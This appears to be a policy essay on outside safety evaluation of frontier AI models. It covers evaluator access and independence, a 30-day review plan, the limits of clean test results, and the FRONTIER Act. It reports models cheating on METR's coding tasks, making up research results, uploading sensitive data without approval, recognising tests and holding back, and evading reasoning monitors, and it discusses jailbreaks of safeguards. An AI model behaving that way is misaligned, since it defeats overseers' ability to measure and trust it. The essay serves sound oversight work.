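Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators who publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a sound reason to give evaluators access, and the ban on vetoes makes it believable. However, the redaction rules that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September allow the company to remove "commercially sensitive" information, which could describe almost anything about how a frontier developer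 works. METR's right to question a redaction publicly is therefore an important protection.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR has the top tier's employee-like access. Readers of a report on Claude should therefore check the evaluator's tier before assuming that Anthropic could not have blocked publication.

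The companies did not offer these terms at first. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. The day before the agreement was announced, METR published a list of demands that included private interviews with staff. A well-known evaluator can evidently bargain for better terms, but a smaller one may need a sponsor to set the same terms for everyone.

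In November OpenAI set out the work of its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can tell that committee, but not the public, about a problem in an internal-only model.

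*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also means that readers may learn of an employee's warning only through a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

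If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company may reasonably withhold years of private messages, but a rule that requires a worried employee to be identified to management before talking to a vetter is much harder to justify.

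The other two agreements serve different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and improve training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and it looks more like consulting than vetting.

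Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four agreements tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A sponsor would have to arrange that separately. Timing leaves another gap, because Apollo's four months end in the spring of 2027 and OpenAI may have released several models by then. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment early that year, with information about how test results affect release decisions, but it and OpenAI have not finalised the details.

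OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a flaw needs to be repaired, and computer security researchers often allow about 90 days for this. But waiting that long to publish a report on a new model could leave readers without it for most of the time they need it. The vetter could publish its main conclusion at launch and withhold only the technical details that would help an attacker.

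### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The stated reason, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contacts with evaluators. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

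A company must be able to act against employees who give away secrets, and outsiders cannot judge this case without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. But even a justified dismissal could discourage other staff from talking to vetters, because people who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

All three researchers later argued that the November agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Sam Altman had promised them employee-like access. The three are in a dispute with the company, but the published restrictions on staff conversations support part of their criticism.

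A sponsor can reduce the uncertainty by having the developer tell staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with the vetter and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. The vetter should also have someone senior to call when an employee is unsure. These measures would protect real secrets better than a vague rule that each employee interprets alone.

### Closeness and independence

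Critics also worry that assessors who share an office with the people they examine will come to adopt their views. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

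The friendships are a problem, but they existed before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, so keeping it outside would not remove them. It would also make problems harder to find. METR needed three weeks inside the company to find a flaw that it thought outsiders would hardly have noticed, and the reviewers at OpenAI discovered missing and falsified records because they could examine the transcripts. Without such access, even an impartial vetter might base its judgment on a description that was wrong.

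Other industries accept the risk and try to control it. American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every plant and rotate them. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. AI vetters could adopt both rules, though the shortage of qualified people makes rotation harder.

Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues who do not work inside the developer should periodically review the assessors' findings. Secrecy makes this harder. After the March pilot, only some of METR's staff saw the report on Anthropic, and they saw a redacted version. Developers also fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, which is a particular concern now that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The contract should therefore name at least one reviewer outside the embedded team who can read everything, and bar that person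 from working on a competitor's models at the same time.

Gyges's point about revocable authority is the hardest to answer. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can stay when the company wants them gone, because the law gives them a right of entry. METR has only Anthropic's agreement, and Transluce and Apollo have agreements that expire within months. Until Congress creates a right of access like the one in the FRONTIER Act, a sponsor can at least make it embarrassing for a developer to end an assessment early. The sponsor can require several weeks' notice and let the vetter publish its findings so far, along with the developer's reasons for stopping.

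## Testing the model and deciding on its release

Access is useful only if the vetter has time to use it. Both the June order and the Hassabis plan allow up to 30 days for an examination. That is about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that a single independent evaluation often needs. To leave the developer time to fix what the vetter finds, the vetter has to run several kinds of test at once.

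### A 30-day review

The schedule below is one way to fit the work in.

| Days | Work | What the vetter should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fix the version | A fingerprint of the model and a list of its safeguards, tools and settings |
| 2–4 | Name the harms | Written thresholds, with the decision that each result would support |
| 4–17 | Measure dangerous abilities | Scores without safeguards, and the effort behind each score |
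| 6–18 | Attack the safeguards | Every successful bypass, what it gave the attacker and how long it took |
| 6–18 | Look for deception and other unwanted conduct | Rates of misbehaviour, with the records of each case |
| 12–19 | Check the developer's own evidence | Repeats of a random sample of the developer's tests |
| 20 | Report preliminary findings | A list of flaws, sent to the developer and the sponsor together |
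| 21–28 | Retest after fixes | Results for the repaired version |
| 29–30 | Write the final report | A recommendation on release |

The version matters because one trained model can become several products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer because it is for trusted defenders of computer systems. A verdict on one would be a poor guide to the other. The vetter can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, so that a sponsor can later confirm which model the vetter examined. It should record the filters and hidden instructions separately, because the developer will probably keep adjusting them.

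A named harm should be specific enough to test. "Misuse for hacking" is too vague, while "an untrained criminal takes over a water company's controls" suggests a test and a threshold. The vetter should set the threshold before seeing any results, because everyone involved will later be tempted to move it. OpenAI, for example, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not crossed its threshold for "Critical" hacking ability because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

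Tests of dangerous abilities can easily underestimate a model, because it may fail only for lack of good instructions or enough attempts. The vetter should therefore test a copy without safeguards, give it good tools and let it try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20, and a criminal can try 20 times. If scores are still rising when the computing budget runs out, the vetter should report them as minimums. A little further training can also bring out an ability that a model is hiding, as it did in the British sandbagging experiment.

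Competent testers can disagree. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biological tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. Different methods could also explain the disagreement, which is a good reason to have two evaluators test for the worst harms.

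When testing safeguards, the number of bypasses matters less than what each one gives an attacker. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Its draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
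- how much skill and how many attempts it takes to use;
- how easily somebody else could find it.

These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic proposed them after losing a model for over two weeks because of a jailbreak it considered minor. A sponsor should have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

The vetter looks for unwanted conduct by setting tasks in which lying, cheating or ignoring a restriction would help the model succeed, then reading its reasoning and checking its actions. OpenAI also takes real requests made to an older model and has the new one respond. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It sometimes made up research results or uploaded sensitive data to unapproved services.

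The developer will have run far more tests than the vetter can, so the vetter should repeat a random sample of them. The vetter should also ask for a list of every test the developer ran, including those missing from the system card, because a developer can mislead the vetter by reporting only its best results, even if it falsifies nothing.

Retesting needs new prompts, since a developer can train a filter to block exactly those in the preliminary report. It also needs harmless requests, to check whether the repair blocks them too. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 in June blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming work. The government lifted its order eighteen days after issuing it, so the eight days in the schedule could be too few for a serious flaw.

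### METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model to selected partners. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon" for software work, which is how long a task would take a person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Transformer says the test set contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

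The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

| How METR counted attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
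| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions presumably rested partly on other evidence, such as OpenAI's answers to METR's questions about risk.

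METR's report gave all three figures and explained why METR trusted none of them, which was more useful than a single number. A careless evaluator could have followed its usual rule and published only 11.3 hours, making the model look unremarkable. But even with METR's report, a sponsor with a rule such as "hold any model above 40 hours" would not have known what to do. The sponsor's rules need to cover inconclusive results as well as good and bad ones.

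Vetters often have less time than the schedule above allows. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had to narrow its examination of OpenAI's Astra model because it had only a few days. When time is short, the vetter should list the harms it did not test for, so that nobody assumes it checked for them and found no problem.

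### What a clean result can show

Suppose a vetter runs a model 3,000 times and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that would make this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

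At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 1,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. The developer can release the model if each failure is a wrong answer to a homework question. But if each one gives somebody working instructions for a pathogen, 3,000 clean runs are far too few, and the developer needs other protections, such as monitoring, that still work when the model fails.

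The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a vetter tries 300 situations ten times each. If the model nearly always behaves the same way in the same situation, the vetter learns little more from the 3,000 runs than it would from 300, and the upper bound is close to 1 per cent.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the tests represent 99 per cent of what people do with the model, and that it never fails there. If it fails a fifth of the time in the remaining 1 per cent, its overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent, twice the supposed maximum. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

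Attackers make this worse because they look for the 1 per cent. Before Fable 5's launch, government testers, private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Within three days of the launch, officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak. The number of hours skilled attackers need to break a safeguard is more informative than its failure rate on random requests.

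### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of them, and behaves perfectly in those. Only the others reveal how it behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it, so the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use becomes:

3 ÷ [3,000 × (1 − a)]

If the model recognises 95 per cent of the tests, only 150 of the 3,000 runs count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to 20,000 failures. If it recognises every test, the absence of failures sets no upper bound.

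Nobody can measure *a* precisely, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken the bound because more of the tests may be uninformative and it is harder to tell which.

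Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations the models treat as unobserved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic about what tests can establish. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue goals beyond their current task. This is reassuring about long-term scheming, but a model that cheats only to finish its current task can still do a lot of damage.

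Tests built from real work help because they give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. By replaying real coding tasks, OpenAI estimated a misbehaviour rate of about 2,500 cases per million tasks, whereas a clean result in artificial tests would have given only an upper bound. A vetter can also make some tests obvious and compare how the model behaves in the two groups. If it behaves much better in the obvious tests, the vetter should discount the clean results. Neither method detects a model that also recognises realistic tests, so the developer still has to monitor the model after release.

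### From findings to a decision

A review can end in four ways.

| Decision | When it fits | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Dangerous abilities stay below the thresholds, even after serious efforts to bring them out | An update that adds no dangerous ability |
| Release with conditions | The model is dangerous without its safeguards, but the safeguards held | GPT-6.2 Astra, with fewer refusals on hacking only for a separately approved group |
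| Selected users first | Defenders need time to prepare, or nobody has tried the safeguards at scale | Mythos 5 |
| Hold | A serious flaw remains, or the results are inconclusive and the release could not be undone | GPT-6.1 Astra |

The same finding can justify different decisions for different kinds of release. If METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol had been the main evidence on a dangerous ability, a cautious sponsor could have allowed a monitored release on OpenAI's own computers, because OpenAI could withdraw the model if the higher figures proved right. Publishing the weights on the same evidence would have been reckless, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn them.

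Conditions should be specific enough for somebody to check. "Block the reported technique in at least 99 per cent of fresh attempts, and repeat the test every month" can be checked, whereas "stronger monitoring" is too vague. Each condition also needs an expiry or review date, because restrictions otherwise tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone.

Releasing a model to selected users first yields a lot of experience quickly. If 20 organisations each ran it 10,000 times a day for two weeks, they would complete 2.8 million runs and have a 94 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in a million runs. They would find ordinary faults, but few of the weaknesses a determined attacker would look for.

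*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an essay on a discussion site, suggests expanding this stage. The proposal is named after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos. A standing group of organisations would get early access to each new model for two or three months and regularly report whether they thought it was safe yet. They would have no authority or liability at first, but the public could compare their reports with what happened later. Governments might eventually require a large majority of them to approve a model before its general release.

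A critic replying to the essay argued that early access gives more power to organisations that already have plenty. Whoever picks the trusted users will favour established institutions, and a capable attacker will work harder than a busy defender to get onto the list. The author answered that the group could rotate and that a few months' advantage is small. The critic is more convincing on timing, because developers earn much of a model's return within months and their customers' advantage may be just as brief. An early-access stage of two or three weeks, with a published criterion for ending it, would keep most of the defensive benefit and limit the unfairness.

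### Who can block a release

A vetter's recommendation to hold a model has very different effects under the arrangements on offer.

| Arrangement | Who can block | Grounds | How long the block lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June order | Nobody | None | No power to block |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one at first | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
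| Hassabis plan, once compulsory | The standards body | The model has not passed the required tests | Until it passes |
| Export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Department | National security | Until the department lifts them |

When an IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act requires within 72 hours, the Commerce Secretary can restrict the model's release, its use inside the company or even its development. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the process would work like this:

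1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
3. Each order states its basis and what the developer must do to have it rescinded.
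4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the fine for obstructing an IVO, and wilful violations would be crimes. These powers are strong and well protected against abuse, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger in time. An IVO that reached a conclusion the day before a launch could take the full 72 hours allowed for a referral, and the model would already be on sale.

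Sexton's main criticism of the bill, in his memo for Third Way, is that it never requires an IVO or an official to decide before release whether to block a model. He is right about the bill as introduced, which leaves the decision to the developer, who has the most to gain from releasing the model. An IVO's referral applies only to imminent catastrophes, so if an IVO found that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but that no disaster was close, the launch could still go ahead.

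METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, so a law that required a yes-or-no answer would have forced somebody to guess. Vetters could also be short of time. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so a vetter that took 30 days over each would have spent about half its time on OpenAI alone.

These objections apply more to a forced verdict than to Sexton's question. Congress could require the IVO to give a signed opinion before each major release, answering "yes", "no" or "the evidence does not settle it". Unless the answer was "yes", the developer would have to wait a fixed period while the Secretary decided, in writing, whether to intervene. This would be a smaller change than creating a licensing agency, and officials could no longer avoid the question by doing nothing. The bill would also need a lower standard for intervening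 than an imminent catastrophe, or the Secretary would usually have no power to act on a "no".

Under the Hassabis plan, the testing body would decide whether a model can be released, but only after the voluntary phase ends and a pass becomes required. A model would then stay off the market until the body finished its work, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a model goes on sale if officials do nothing.

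### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that officials had no legal authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. In June officials restricted two more releases, still without a published standard.

| Date | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
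|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both, Mythos 5 only to trusted partners | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using them; Anthropic shuts them down for everyone | |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 go to about 100 US companies and agencies | OpenAI launches to about 20 approved organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
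| 7 July | | OpenAI announces a public launch |
| 9 July | | The public launch takes place |

The figures for approved organisations come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The order against Anthropic arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not immediately check its users' nationality. By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood the government's concern to be the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, adds that officials had first demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, which it had not done, for reasons that remain unclear.

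Anthropic tested the jailbreak and found that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. If these findings are right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models so others could check it, and the government published no evidence against it.

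The suspension ended after Anthropic trained the new filter. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the government relaxed the controls. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff to help its testers, and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

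Officials had some reason for caution, because the model beneath Fable's safeguards was unusually good at hacking and nobody could be sure in the first hours that the jailbreak was as narrow as it looked. A pause of a few days while CAISI checked would have been easy to defend. But a better filter and a retest finally resolved the matter, and a published procedure could have required both while most people kept using the model.

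The government treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities before launch, and at their request it began with a limited preview (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). OpenAI proposed customers for the preview, and the government commented on the names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

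CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the result as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed that the public launch took place on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

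The official's answer is correct under the June order, but a request that the government says a company was free to ignore is harder to appeal against than a refusal. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI could hardly be confident that it was free to ignore the request. Ball complained in his June essay on Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He expected officials to keep saying no until they had a standard. They said yes within two weeks, but the public still doesn't know which test results changed their minds.

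The FRONTIER Act would have changed the Fable case more than the GPT-5.6 one. Under the bill, federal bodies could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. To issue one, the Secretary would have had to explain how the jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, which would have been difficult if Haiku could do the same. But an administration could try to avoid this limit by citing another national security ground, and the bill would not stop it from making informal requests.

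### New reviews and missed deadlines

A favourable report applies to the model as the vetter examined it. Developers change their models constantly, so a full review after every change would be impossible, and a review only after a change of name would miss a lot. The sponsor should list the events that call for a new one:

- further training that raises a dangerous ability above the level in the report;
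- new tools, internet access or ways of running the model, even if the weights stay the same;
- weaker safeguards, or the same safeguards for a much larger group of users;
- publication of the weights;
- a jailbreak or incident above an agreed level of severity;
- the report's expiry date.

The way a developer runs a model belongs on the list, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. According to Buntz, its score on a test of practical coding rose from 88.8 to 91.9 when OpenAI switched on a mode that hands parts of a task to other agents. The gain is modest, but the weights did not change, so a fingerprint of them would not have revealed the difference.

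Most changes need only a partial review. The vetter can run a short set of secret tests after each update and do a full review if any score moves by more than an agreed amount. This relies less on the developer's judgement of whether a change is important. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary define a "substantial" modification within 180 days, but the definition would mainly determine when a developer must publish a new report, and would not trigger a new examination by the IVO.

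Reviews should also begin well before the public launch. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. An outside vetter that joined the earlier review could prepare its tests on a nearly finished model and keep the 30 days for the final version.

Some reviews will still run late. Under the June order, the developer can release its model when the 30 days are over. A developer could exploit such a rule by answering questions slowly until the time ran out. If a late review blocked the release instead, an official could keep a model off the market by never finishing the review, without having to give a reason.

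American merger law offers a compromise. Companies that plan a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait generally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it, so the companies gain nothing by stalling. They can then merge unless the government goes to court, which means officials cannot block a deal just by delaying a decision.

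For AI, the clock should likewise stop while the developer owes the vetter access or answers. If the vetter is late, the sponsor could allow one short extension and publish the reasons. After that, the developer could sell a model it can still withdraw, provided it kept the safeguards at their strictest and stated publicly that the review was unfinished. The developer should keep the weights private until the review is complete, but it should have a quick appeal to a court if the vetter or an official keeps missing deadlines.
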